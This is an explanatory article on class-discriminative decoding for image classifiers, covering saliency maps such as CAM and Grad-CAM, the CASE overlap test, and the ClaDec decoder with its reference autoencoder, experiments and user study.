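# Class-discriminative decoding: explaining what an image classifier has learned by decoding its activations for a chosen class

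## Activations, saliency maps and decoders

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "palace". Class-discriminative decoding is a way of explaining what such a network has learned by translating its latent activations, the numbers it computes internally for a picture, into something a person can read, such as another picture, a grid of class scores or a sentence. The decoding is class-discriminative when the result depends on which class one asks about, so that the same photograph yields one explanation for "cat" and another for "dog". The term covers a family of methods rather than a single established one. Researchers have reached these methods from several directions, mostly without a common vocabulary.

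People who want to explain a classifier's output usually encounter saliency maps before decoding. A saliency map is a heatmap over one image that marks the regions a method scores as important for a prediction. Saliency maps need little compute, and the best-known methods for making them take a class as an input. Much of the argument for decoding is based on the information that saliency maps leave out.

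### Encoder and head

A layer is one stage of a network's computation, and one can cut a classifier in two after any of them. The part before the cut, the encoder $g$, turns an image $x$ into activations $A = g(x)$. The part after it, the head $h$, turns the activations into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits:

$$f(x) = h(g(x))$$

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) uses this form with a linear head. Finally, the softmax converts logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. This causes a problem for saliency maps, as discussed later.

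In a convolutional neural network (CNN), each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Deeper layers respond to more abstract patterns on coarser grids. In ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, the last convolutional output for a 224×224-pixel picture has 2,048 channels of 7×7 cells (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025, *FeatInv*). Each cell lines up with a block of 32×32 pixels, but a much wider area of the picture can influence its value.

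Many CNNs then apply global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its mean. With $Z$ cells in the grid and $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$, column $j$, the pooled value is $F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$. The head is a weighted sum of these means (leaving out a constant):

$$f_c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k$$

The weight $w^c_k$ is how much the logit of class $c$ changes when channel $k$ increases by one unit, and it may be negative. A vision transformer, the main alternative to the CNN, cuts the image into small squares and keeps one vector, called a patch token, for each square.

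### Gradient saliency, CAM and Grad-CAM

The oldest of the three standard maps works directly on pixels. If a classifier were linear, the size of each pixel's weight would give that pixel's importance. Deep networks are far from linear, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replace the network near a given image $I_0$ by its best linear approximation. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class's logit with respect to the pixels, and the map takes the largest absolute value over the three colour channels:

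$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial I} \right|_{I_0}$$

Computing a saliency map takes only one backward pass through the network. A small change to a bright pixel would move the logit a lot, but the map doesn't show whether it would move up or down, because the absolute value discards the sign.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, which needs no derivatives. Average pooling and the weighted sum are both linear, so one can weight the channels first, which gives a map, and then average that map over positions.

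$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad f_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)$$

The map therefore divides the logit exactly among positions in the last layer. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a photograph whose correct label is "dome", the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part of the building and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. Using the method on older networks meant replacing the several layers between the last convolution and the output with pooling, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases.

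Grad-CAM removes that restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtain the channel weights from gradients, whatever the head looks like, and then keep only the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. On a network with average pooling and a linear head, $\alpha^c_k$ equals $w^c_k$ up to the constant factor $1/Z$, so Grad-CAM reduces to CAM apart from this clipping. The clipping helps the map locate objects. Without it, the share of ImageNet validation images on which the map gave a wrong label or box rose from about 60% to 75%. Negative values tend to fall on objects of other classes.

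Selvaraju and colleagues also introduced the term "class-discriminative" to this field, for a visualisation that localises the target category in the image. They found that fine-grained gradient pictures hardly change when the target is switched from "cat" to "dog", even though the computation starts from a different logit. When they showed 43 online workers visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object, the workers named the intended one in 44% of cases from the gradient picture alone, and in 61% when that picture was multiplied by the Grad-CAM map.

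### A small example

In a simple example, a network's last layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid, and its head scores two classes, cat and dog. Channel 1 responds to pointed ears and channel 2 to long muzzles. The photograph has a cat at the top left and a dog along the bottom. The weights for channels 1 and 2 are 3 and −1 for cat, and −1 and 2 for dog.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
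|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| CAM, cat | 12 | 0 | −2 | −6 | 1 |
| CAM, dog | −4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM, cat | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM, dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The top-left entry of the cat map is 3×4 − 1×0 = 12, and the other entries are calculated the same way. The mean of each CAM is the logit for its class, which is 1 for cat and 3 for dog. The softmax turns that gap of 2 into a probability of about 88% for dog. Grad-CAM's weights are a quarter as large because the grid has four cells. It also sets negative entries to zero, so its maps no longer add up to the logits. The same image still produces clearly different maps for the two classes, as the method intends.

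We can add a third channel that responds to grass, with a value of 8 at the top right, zero elsewhere, and a weight of 5 for both classes. Both CAMs gain 40 at the top right, which becomes the highest cell in each. Both logits rise by 10, so the probability of dog stays at 88%. The grass doesn't affect the choice between the two animals, even though it now dominates both explanations.

Setpal and Liu proved more generally that adding the same map, whatever it is, to every class's map leaves the softmax output unchanged. They fix this by subtracting one class's map from another's. In the example, dog minus cat gives −16, 0, 6 and 18, with or without the grass, and the mean is 2, the difference between the logits. The difference maps between a class and all its rivals determine that class's probability exactly, which a single class's map cannot do.

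### Whether real maps separate the classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how often this problem arises in trained networks. For each image, they made one map for the class the network ranked first and another for the runner-up. They kept the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured what share of those pixels the two maps had in common. A method passed on a given network if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, at the 5% level, showed that the median overlap was below 50%. This standard is lenient, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%.

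They ran five CAM methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM) on four CNNs trained on ImageNet. For each network, they drew 1,000 validation images and kept those it classified correctly. Ten of the 20 method-network combinations failed. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM both failed on ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG, LayerCAM failed on ResNet and VGG, Grad-CAM++ failed only on ResNet, and Score-CAM failed only on VGG.

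All five passed on the remaining network, DenseNet, but this result depended on the choice of layer. When Williamson and colleagues took the maps from DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolution, four of the five failed there too. Fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class at the convolution, compared with around 1,050 at the normalisation layer. They interpret this to mean that a few selective channels keep the classes apart, while broad activity blurs them together. A user who follows the common practice of taking "the last layer" may therefore get either outcome.

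A failure in this test has two possible causes, which the overlap score cannot distinguish. The method may be insensitive to the label, or the evidence for both labels may lie in the same place. Most ImageNet pictures show a single object, and if the top two guesses are both terrier breeds, a correct map for either could well cover the same head. The second cause probably accounts for some of the ten failures. Either way, the user gets two nearly identical heatmaps that don't explain why the classifier ranked one label above the other.

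Contrasting the target class with similar classes helps here, as it did in the small example. The CASE method removes from the target class's gradient whatever it shares with the gradients of the three classes the network most often confuses with the target. CASE passed the test on all four networks and on both DenseNet layers. Deleting the pixels it ranked highest generally lowered the network's confidence about as much as deleting those ranked highest by other methods, though on VGG the drop was 13 percentage points, compared with 15 for both LayerCAM and Score-CAM. The pixels that distinguish two classes are not necessarily the ones that most strongly support the predicted class.

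### What a good map still leaves open

Even a map that passes shows only which part of the image mattered, not what the network detected there. In the small example, channel 1 might respond to orange fur rather than ears, and the maps would be identical. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a real case. A map for the Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, marks the bird's head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the network used the stripe's colour or its shape. Across bird species, the maps almost always point to the head or upper body. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes the same problem with aircraft, where heat over a fuselage may mean that the network has learned the plane's geometry, its markings,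 or something in the surroundings that tends to go with them.

A saliency map also doesn't show what information the network has discarded. Training rewards a classifier for predicting the right label, which it can do while ignoring a dog's pose, the number of dogs, or which way they face. A heatmap over the dog looks the same whether or not the activations retain these details.

A saliency map covers only one picture, so a rule that holds for all pictures of a class has to come from somewhere else, usually from a person who looks at many maps. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on more balanced test data. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.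 After they added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps helped uncover the bias, but they showed only which regions mattered, and the researchers had to infer that the network was using gender. People might miss a less familiar shortcut, such as a texture that a scanner leaves on X-ray images.

Bigger networks do not seem to produce better maps. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks and five explanation methods on three image collections in which the relevant region was known. In most comparisons, maps from deeper networks with more parameters matched that region no better. In some settings, a network predicted well but its maps missed the region almost entirely.

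### Decoding, and how a class enters it

Decoding aims to recover the content of the activations. A decoder is a function that maps activations to a readable form, and it may be a trained network or a fixed formula. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares the two standard ways to decode activations into images. The first starts from some image and adjusts its pixels until its activations match those of the original, with an extra term that favours natural-looking images. The second trains a separate network on many pairs of activations and images, which can then decode new activations in a single pass. The resulting image, called the reconstruction, shows roughly what the activations still determine about the input.

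On its own, such a reconstruction has the opposite weakness to a heatmap. Zhou and colleagues had already objected that inverting deep features shows what information a network preserves, but not how much any of it matters. Researchers have addressed this by bringing a class into the decoding in very different ways. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, include the class in the decoder's training. Teterwak and colleagues decode the logits themselves. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) edits activations until they cross from one class to another. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) renders each channel as an image and sums the images using the classifier's own weights.

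| The class enters as | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A training loss | A penalty applies whenever the classifier gives the reconstruction the wrong label | Schneider and Vlachos |
| The code itself | The decoder receives the vector of logits and nothing else about the image | Teterwak and colleagues |
| A direction of editing | Activations move along $w^t - w^s$, from source class $s$ to target class $t$ | *Looking in the mirror* |
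| Channel weights | Images of single channels add up with weights $w^c_k$ | Shu |
| A readout matrix | The head's weights turn each patch token into class scores | Class readout in vision transformers |
| A selector of features | A ranking by contribution to the class decides which features to show | Achtibat and colleagues |
| A target to maximise | A search produces an image with a high logit for the class | Simonyan and colleagues |

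The rows differ in how freely a user can ask about another class. With channel weights or a readout matrix, the user can swap in the numbers for a different class and immediately get a new result for the same image. A training loss offers much less freedom. In the scheme of Schneider and Vlachos, the penalty uses the image's true label, and the finished decoder returns one reconstruction per layer. The classes influence this reconstruction, but the user can't ask the decoder about a particular class. The logit vector lies in between, since it contains all the classes together and the user has to alter it to ask about one of them.

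Maximising a target requires no input photograph. Simonyan and colleagues search for the image $I$ that maximises $f_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$, where the second term keeps the pixel values small. They use the logit rather than the probability because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. The resulting image illustrates the class in general, not the reasons for any single prediction.

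### Two questions for every decoding

A decoded image is more persuasive than a heatmap but easier to misinterpret, because its content may come from the decoder rather than the classifier. The decoder's share can be large. Teterwak and colleagues point out that if the search method omits the term that favours natural pictures, the result does not look like a natural image at all, even though its activations match. A modern image generator adds far more, because it has learned a generative prior from huge numbers of photographs and can supply plausible fur or a plausible background where the activations specify neither. Missing detail can also be misleading, since a patch may be blurred because the classifier discarded the detail or merely because the decoder is weak. To address this, Schneider and Vlachos train a reference autoencoder, a network of the same design whose only task is to reproduce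 images, and attribute to the classifier only differences that the reference does not show.

The other question is whether the classifier uses what the decoder reveals. In the small example, the grass produces the highest activation value of any cell, so a perfectly accurate decoder would draw it vividly, even though it has no bearing on cat versus dog. Checking that the classifier gives the decoded picture the same label would not expose this problem, because the picture also contains the dog.

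An intervention tests whether a prediction depends on part of the activations or the input by changing or removing that part and measuring the effect on the prediction. Sharma sets a single learned feature to zero inside an aircraft classifier, and separately blurs the image patch where that feature is strongest. Random features and random patches serve as controls. Another baseline passes the activations through the decoder with nothing removed, to measure the damage decoding alone causes.

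The measured effect of removing a channel also depends on the metric. Sharma records both the logit of the true class and the margin, which is the gap between that logit and the highest competing one. Removing the grass channel would lower the dog logit from 13 to 3 but leave the margin unchanged at 2.

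## A decoder trained on a frozen classifier's layer

Schneider and Vlachos's method, ClaDec (short for "classifier-decoder"), uses the first layers of a trained classifier as the encoder of an autoencoder and trains only the decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, had already done this with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They froze its weights and trained a second network to reconstruct each photograph from its activations at a chosen layer. ClaDec adds a reference for judging the decoded pictures and an optional loss term that uses the class labels to train the decoder.

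A later paper, *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022), has the fullest set of experiments. It uses two small, old CNNs, VGG-11 and ResNet-10, on 32×32-pixel images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs in 100 classes). The classifiers reached accuracies above 99%, 92% and 45% respectively. The numbers below may not carry over to large modern classifiers.

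### Training the decoder

The user picks a layer, and the part of the classifier up to that layer becomes the encoder $g$. Each training image $x$ passes through $g$, and the decoder $D$ turns the activations into a reconstruction $\hat{x} = D(g(x))$. Training changes only the weights of $D$ to reduce the squared error $\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$ over all pixels. It requires images similar to those the classifier learned from, but no labels.

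Squared error has a predictable side effect. Many different images can produce the same activations, and the decoder has to give one answer for all of them. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that the answer with the lowest expected error is the average of those images:

$$D^*(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid g(x) = a\,]$$

Suppose half the handbags that produce certain activations have a white strap at some pixel (value 1), and the other half have black background there (value 0). If the decoder outputs grey (0.5), the squared error is always 0.25. If it outputs white or black, the error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. The decoder therefore learns to output grey, and a blurred strap means that the activations don't determine whether there is a strap or where it is.

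The same averaging can also add details that the original image lacks. If nine in ten of those handbags have the strap, the pixel gets the value 0.9, and the reconstruction shows a strap even for a bag without one. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this when they decoded HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, computed from greyscale pictures. The features contained no colour, yet the decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. In other cases it left areas grey or chose the wrong colour. A detail in a reconstruction may therefore come from the activations, or only from what usually goes with them in the training pictures.

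### The reference autoencoder

A reconstruction may also lack a detail because the decoder cannot reproduce it, so Schneider and Vlachos use a reference autoencoder, RefAE. It has the same architecture as ClaDec, but its encoder and decoder are trained together. An explanation consists of the original image, the RefAE reconstruction and the ClaDec reconstruction.

Schneider and Vlachos attribute a missing detail to the classifier's activations only if RefAE keeps it and ClaDec loses it. For handbags decoded from the last layer of a Fashion-MNIST classifier, which holds just ten numbers, both reconstructions lose the fabric's texture. Only RefAE keeps the bags' shades of grey, so they conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on exact shades. They can't conclude the same about texture, because RefAE loses it too.

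Dosovitskiy and Brox had made a similar comparison for AlexNet as a whole, whereas ClaDec makes it for each image. An autoencoder of the same design could rebuild images almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer, while reconstructions from the frozen AlexNet were noticeably worse. They took this gap as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet lost by being trained for classification.

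A linear example shows why the two reconstructions should differ. Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers with mean zero, $x_1$ with variance 9 and $x_2$ with variance 1. The encoder can pass on only one number. The best autoencoder keeps $x_1$, because it varies more, and has an average squared error of 1. A classifier whose score depends only on $x_2$ passes on $x_2$, and the best decoder for it has an average squared error of 9. ClaDec's reconstruction is much worse overall, but it recovers $x_2$, the only number the classifier uses, exactly.

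The comparison has two weaknesses. First, RefAE's encoder is trained to produce activations that its decoder can use, but the classifier's layers are not, so a detail may survive in the classifier's activations in a form this decoder can't extract. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, found that larger decoders kept recovering more from layers that compress their input, so any one decoder gives only a lower limit on what can be recovered. Second, the comparison reveals details the decoder can't draw, but not details it adds because they were common in its training pictures. For example, if ClaDec draws a blue sky because most similar training pictures have one, its picture will still match one that RefAE draws from activations that record the sky.

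### What the reconstructions show

For layers near the input, the two reconstructions look much alike. For later layers, ClaDec's reconstructions become blurrier and more generic, some more than others. T-shirts change little, while handbags take on a standard shape. In the reconstruction of a CIFAR-100 photograph of a palm tree on a beach, the fronds turn downwards, as on a more typical palm, and greenery replaces the sand, but the sky stays blue. A pale lion gains stronger colours, and its face shrinks, so more of the background shows.

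Comparing the decoded images across layers is most informative when the classifier makes a mistake. In one misclassified picture of a sandal, the openings between the straps have disappeared by the third layer from the end, and the shoe looks like a sneaker, whereas a correctly classified sandal still has the openings at that layer. A misclassified bag develops two sleeve-like stumps and starts to resemble a T-shirt. In a handwritten 9 that the network labels 7, the loop is already slightly open three layers from the end and opens further in the next layer. A Grad-CAM map of the same digit shows little about how the error arose.

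A more serious CIFAR-100 example is a photograph of a Black girl, which the network misclassifies. In the reconstructions, her hair changes to a more common style between the fourth and third layers from the end, her skin colour changes one layer later, and the final image shows a white woman. The reference reconstruction stays fairly close to the photograph, which suggests that the classifier's later activations no longer record her appearance well. The decoder averages over the training pictures, so the substituted features probably reflect the people who appear most often in them.

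Schneider and Vlachos describe the generic shapes as prototypes that the network has learned. The averaging formula gives a simpler explanation. If the activations don't distinguish between kinds of handle, the decoder produces the average handle, whether or not the classifier responds to handles of that shape. Similarly, the blue sky behind the palm could appear in the reconstruction because the activations encode it or because palms usually stand against blue skies. The reconstruction is better evidence of what the classifier fails to distinguish than of what it responds to.

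ClaDec's reconstructions depend on the classifier. When Schneider and Vlachos decoded the same photographs from VGG-11 and ResNet-10, ClaDec's reconstructions differed in the ground under the palm, the shape of the palm's crown and the colours of the lion, while the two reference reconstructions looked similar.

They also trained decoders on only part of a layer. With about 2% of the channels in VGG's last convolutional layer, some classes of clothing remained recognisable as generic examples, while others turned into faint overlays, such as a sneaker on top of trousers. These overlays are again averages, over classes that the selected channels don't separate. With a single channel, one can only guess the class. This roughly shows which classes a group of channels separates, but channels overlap so much that a good reconstruction doesn't prove any one of them is necessary.

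### Layer depth and class information

Schneider and Vlachos test whether ClaDec's reconstructions keep what matters for classification by training one new classifier from scratch on them and another on RefAE's. RefAE's reconstructions are closer to the original images, so the classifier trained on them should do better unless ClaDec's show the class more clearly. The table gives averages over five runs for two of the six combinations of network and dataset.

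| Network and data | Layer, from the end | Error, ClaDec | Error, RefAE | Accuracy, ClaDec | Accuracy, RefAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, Fashion-MNIST | Last | 0.240 | 0.038 | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| | Second | 0.109 | 0.017 | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| | Third | 0.062 | 0.013 | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| | Fifth | 0.038 | 0.002 | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-100 | Last | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| | Second | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
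| | Third | 0.014 | 0.001 | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| | Fifth | 0.003 | 0.005 | 60.4% | 60.5% |

ClaDec's error generally grows as the decoded layer gets closer to the output, and it grows much faster than RefAE's in absolute terms. Across five layers in each of the six combinations, the new classifier did better on ClaDec's pictures than on RefAE's in 23 of 30 cases, often by less than one percentage point. The clearest gains, up to 7 points, were on CIFAR-100.

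Four of the seven exceptions concern the last layer, where the activations are the class scores. These scores are the network's complete answer, which is right for more than 45% of CIFAR-100 test images. But a new classifier recovered the right class from only 38.9% of ResNet's decoded pictures and 31% of VGG's, so decoding must have lost some of the class information. In their first paper, Schneider and Vlachos found the opposite for the last layer of a smaller network, VGG-5, on Fashion-MNIST, where ClaDec scored 89% and RefAE 83%. The result for this layer evidently depends on the network.

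In the last row of the table, the reference, RefAE, has a higher error than ClaDec. RefAE could in principle have learned the same encoder weights as the classifier, so with perfect training its error could never be higher. Its training therefore did not reach the best solution, and small differences between the two reconstructions may come from imperfect training.

Higher accuracy on ClaDec's pictures also shows only that class information reaches them, not that a person could point to it. The original classifier learned from labels, so its activations already separate the classes, and some of that separation passes into the pictures. *The learning phases in NN (2022)* takes a more direct approach. It trains a simple linear classifier on a layer's activations to measure class information, and a decoder to measure how well the input can be rebuilt.

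### Trained and untrained classifiers

Schneider and Vlachos also varied how long the classifier trained before they froze it. They decoded the last convolutional layer of a ten-class VGG network and measured the error on a different scale from the table above. The error was 5.4 with untrained, random weights. It rose to 6.4 after one pass through the training data and 6.6 after four, then fell to 6.1 after 64. RefAE's error stayed at about 3.3 throughout.

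The decoder thus reconstructed images more faithfully from an untrained network than from a trained one. Schneider and Vlachos explain this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that random projections to fewer dimensions roughly preserve the distances between points. Random layers keep some of all the information in an image, while training makes them keep mainly what helps to predict the label. New classifiers trained on the reconstructions support this explanation. Their accuracy was 85.0% with reconstructions from the untrained network and 89.5% with those from the fully trained one, even though the latter were less faithful to the originals.

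Spiridonov and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in larger networks. They measured how well a decoder can rebuild small patches of each layer's own input, rather than the whole image. In 10 of 13 trained models, including eight of the nine trained on ImageNet, random weights preserved more on average than learned ones. The average difference was often tiny, such as 0.3 percentage points of variance for ResNet-50, but it reached 10 points for AlexNet. The degree to which a layer compresses its input predicted its information loss more consistently than its depth did. Much of the increasing blur in ClaDec's reconstructions from later layers may therefore come from the architecture.

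The gap between ClaDec's error and RefAE's was 2.1 before the classifier was trained and 2.7 after full training, so about three-quarters of the final gap was there from the start. The size of the gap does not show whether the same details were missing both times. A difference from RefAE can be attributed to the classifier's activations, as Schneider and Vlachos say, but not necessarily to what the classifier learned. Decoding an untrained copy of the classifier as well would help show which differences come from training.

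### Adding the class to the decoder's training

The basic decoder aims only to match pixels. An extended version also penalises reconstructions that the frozen classifier labels wrongly:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = (1-\alpha)\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \alpha\,\ell\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the image's true label and $\ell$ is the classification loss, which is high when the classifier gives that label a low probability. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which gives the basic decoder, to 1, which removes the pixel term.

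Schneider and Vlachos present $\alpha$ as controlling a trade-off between comprehensibility and fidelity. They measure comprehensibility by how close a reconstruction is to the original, reasoning that people understand familiar-looking pictures more easily. They again measure fidelity by the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the reconstructions. The results below are for the last convolutional layer on Fashion-MNIST.

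| $\alpha$ | Error, VGG | Accuracy, VGG | Error, ResNet | Accuracy, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% | 12.2 | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% | 13.3 | 90.9% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% | 34.5 | 91.1% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% | 416.5 | 91.2% |

The first ClaDec paper reverses the $\alpha$ labels in its version of this table. As $\alpha$ grows, the pictures lose detail and become more uniform. For example, handbag handles vary widely when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and look nearly the same when it is large. At $\alpha = 1$, people can't recognise the pictures, but the new classifiers do as well on them as on any others, or slightly better.

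That last result casts doubt on the measure of fidelity. Feedback through the classifier trains the decoder to make each picture score well for its class. The decoder can do this by showing more clearly what the activations contain, or by adding any pattern that raises the score. Both raise the accuracy of a new classifier, but only the first explains anything. *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations (2026)* uses a decoder of the second kind, trained only on a frozen classifier's loss, to produce images that remain useful to that classifier while keeping less of the detail that other models could exploit.

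Very small changes to the picture may be enough to change the classifier's response substantially. For VGG, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 increases the pixel error by only 11%, while the classification loss falls from 4.4 to 0.75. A person might notice little difference between the two pictures.

Using the true label is also a problem when the classifier gets a training image wrong, because the penalty then rewards the decoder for drawing evidence of the correct class. An explanation of the mistake should show evidence for the class the classifier predicted, so that prediction would be a better target for understanding errors.

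### Reconstructions that the classifier labels differently

Leaving out the classification loss also has a risk, because the classifier may misclassify the reconstructions. With $\alpha = 0$, the VGG classifier's loss on the reconstructions was 4.4. If this is the usual cross-entropy, giving all ten classes equal probability would give a loss of about 2.3, so the classifier must have been confidently wrong about a fair number of pictures decoded from its own activations.

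Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, warn of exactly this. They train what they call decodable neural networks, in which nothing is frozen. The classifier and a decoder learn together, and the total loss adds the average reconstruction error over all $L$ layers to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{\beta}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert x - D(A_l) \rVert^2$$

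where $A_l$ stands for the activations of layer $l$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second part. The classifier therefore learns activations that are easy to decode. In their image tests, with plain eight-layer networks, this did not reduce accuracy. It was 88.8% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 87.7% for a standard network, and 90.8% for both on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. On two collections of speech recordings, accuracy fell slightly, from 94.5% to 93.8% and from 42.4% to 41.4%. Training took about six times as long.

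The decoded pictures resemble ClaDec's. Logos and shoe straps vanish in the later layers, a tank top becomes an ordinary T-shirt, and a misclassified dress turns into a shirt. But Wu and colleagues caution against reading the pictures as a view of what the network has learned. The loss does not require the classifier to give $D(A_l)$ the same label as $x$. A reconstruction can look like the input to a person and still produce a different output, in which case it explains the prediction poorly.

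One remedy is to feed reconstructions back into the classifier and train the decoder so that they get the right label, as Wu and colleagues do in an extended version of their network. But after this training, whether the reconstructions get the right label is no longer an informative test of the decoder. ClaDec's classification loss has the same problem. Comparing all the activations that the original and the reconstruction produce at the chosen layer would be a stricter test, because the labels can match even when those activations differ greatly.

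In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network to detect beards in portraits while penalising it whenever a separate classifier could tell from the decoded pictures whether the person was bald. The decoder might have avoided the penalty just by making baldness undetectable to that classifier, so they also tested the activations directly. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to predict baldness. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.108, compared with 0.383 for a standard network. The activations therefore contained less usable information about baldness, which the decoded pictures alone could not have shown.

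### Comparison with Grad-CAM

Schneider and Vlachos also tested whether ClaDec can identify the important parts of an image. They covered a 12×12-pixel square with grey at each of 16 positions. ClaDec's score for a square $O$ is the change in the reconstruction inside it, where $\hat{x}^{O}$ is the reconstruction of the covered image:

$$R(O) = \sum_{i \in O} (\hat{x}^{O}_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

For Grad-CAM, the score is the sum of the heatmap values inside the square. The test then measured the classifier's accuracy with the highest-scoring square covered in every image, and again with the lowest-scoring square covered. A good method should produce a large difference between the two accuracies. The table gives this difference in percentage points, with ClaDec first and Grad-CAM second.

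| Layer, from the end | VGG, CIFAR-100 | VGG, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 12.2 / 0.0 | 12.4 / 0.0 | 14.3 / 15.2 | 10.0 / 3.7 |
| Third | 8.8 / 2.3 | 13.5 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 10.5 | 1.1 / 1.9 |
| Fifth | 4.2 / 5.0 | 6.4 / 3.6 | −1.3 / 1.5 | 0.6 / 0.1 |

Including MNIST, ClaDec had the larger difference in eight of nine comparisons on VGG but only four of nine on ResNet, mainly because of the size of the grid. VGG shrinks a 32×32 image so quickly that its last layers have a single cell, and Grad-CAM then gives every pixel the same score. Its zeros in the table amount to choosing a square at random. ResNet keeps a 4×4 grid until just before the output, which lets Grad-CAM give different regions different scores. Grad-CAM would not have this problem on ImageNet-sized pictures, where the last convolutional grid is usually larger.

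ClaDec's score has its own defect in early layers, where the reconstruction reproduces the grey square. The score then mostly measures the contrast between the grey and whatever it covers. In photographs of a mouse and a woman, the white background scored highest for relevance and the darker subject lowest. Unlike Grad-CAM's score, ClaDec's also doesn't depend on a chosen class.

### The user study

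Schneider and Vlachos recruited 59 participants online to find out whether people without technical knowledge can use the reconstructions. Forty-nine of them said they did not know what deep learning is. Each participant compared five Fashion-MNIST pictures with their reconstructions from VGG-11's second-to-last layer and described what the AI had kept or changed. Together they gave 295 written answers about 100 pictures.

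About two-thirds of the answers mentioned overall shape, and more than 90% of those said it had stayed the same. About 40% mentioned a specific feature, 29% colour or shade, 24% pattern or texture, and 15% a logo or brand name. One participant wrote that the AI "preserves the shape, but erases the patterns and also the zipper", and concluded that the sweater had become a shirt. In about 1% of answers, participants could recognise the item only in the reconstruction.

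Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the answers correct, which means only that participants described visible differences accurately. The instructions had mentioned shape, texture and grey tone, which may have steered people towards those answers. Participants did not see the reference reconstructions, so they could not practise separating the classifier's effect from the decoder's. The researchers left out these reconstructions to keep the task simple and chose a setting in which RefAE's pictures were close to the originals. The study had no comparison group with heatmaps and did not ask participants to predict what the classifier would do with a new picture. It shows that the pictures are easy to describe, but not that they help people understand the classifier.

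### Larger images and newer encoders

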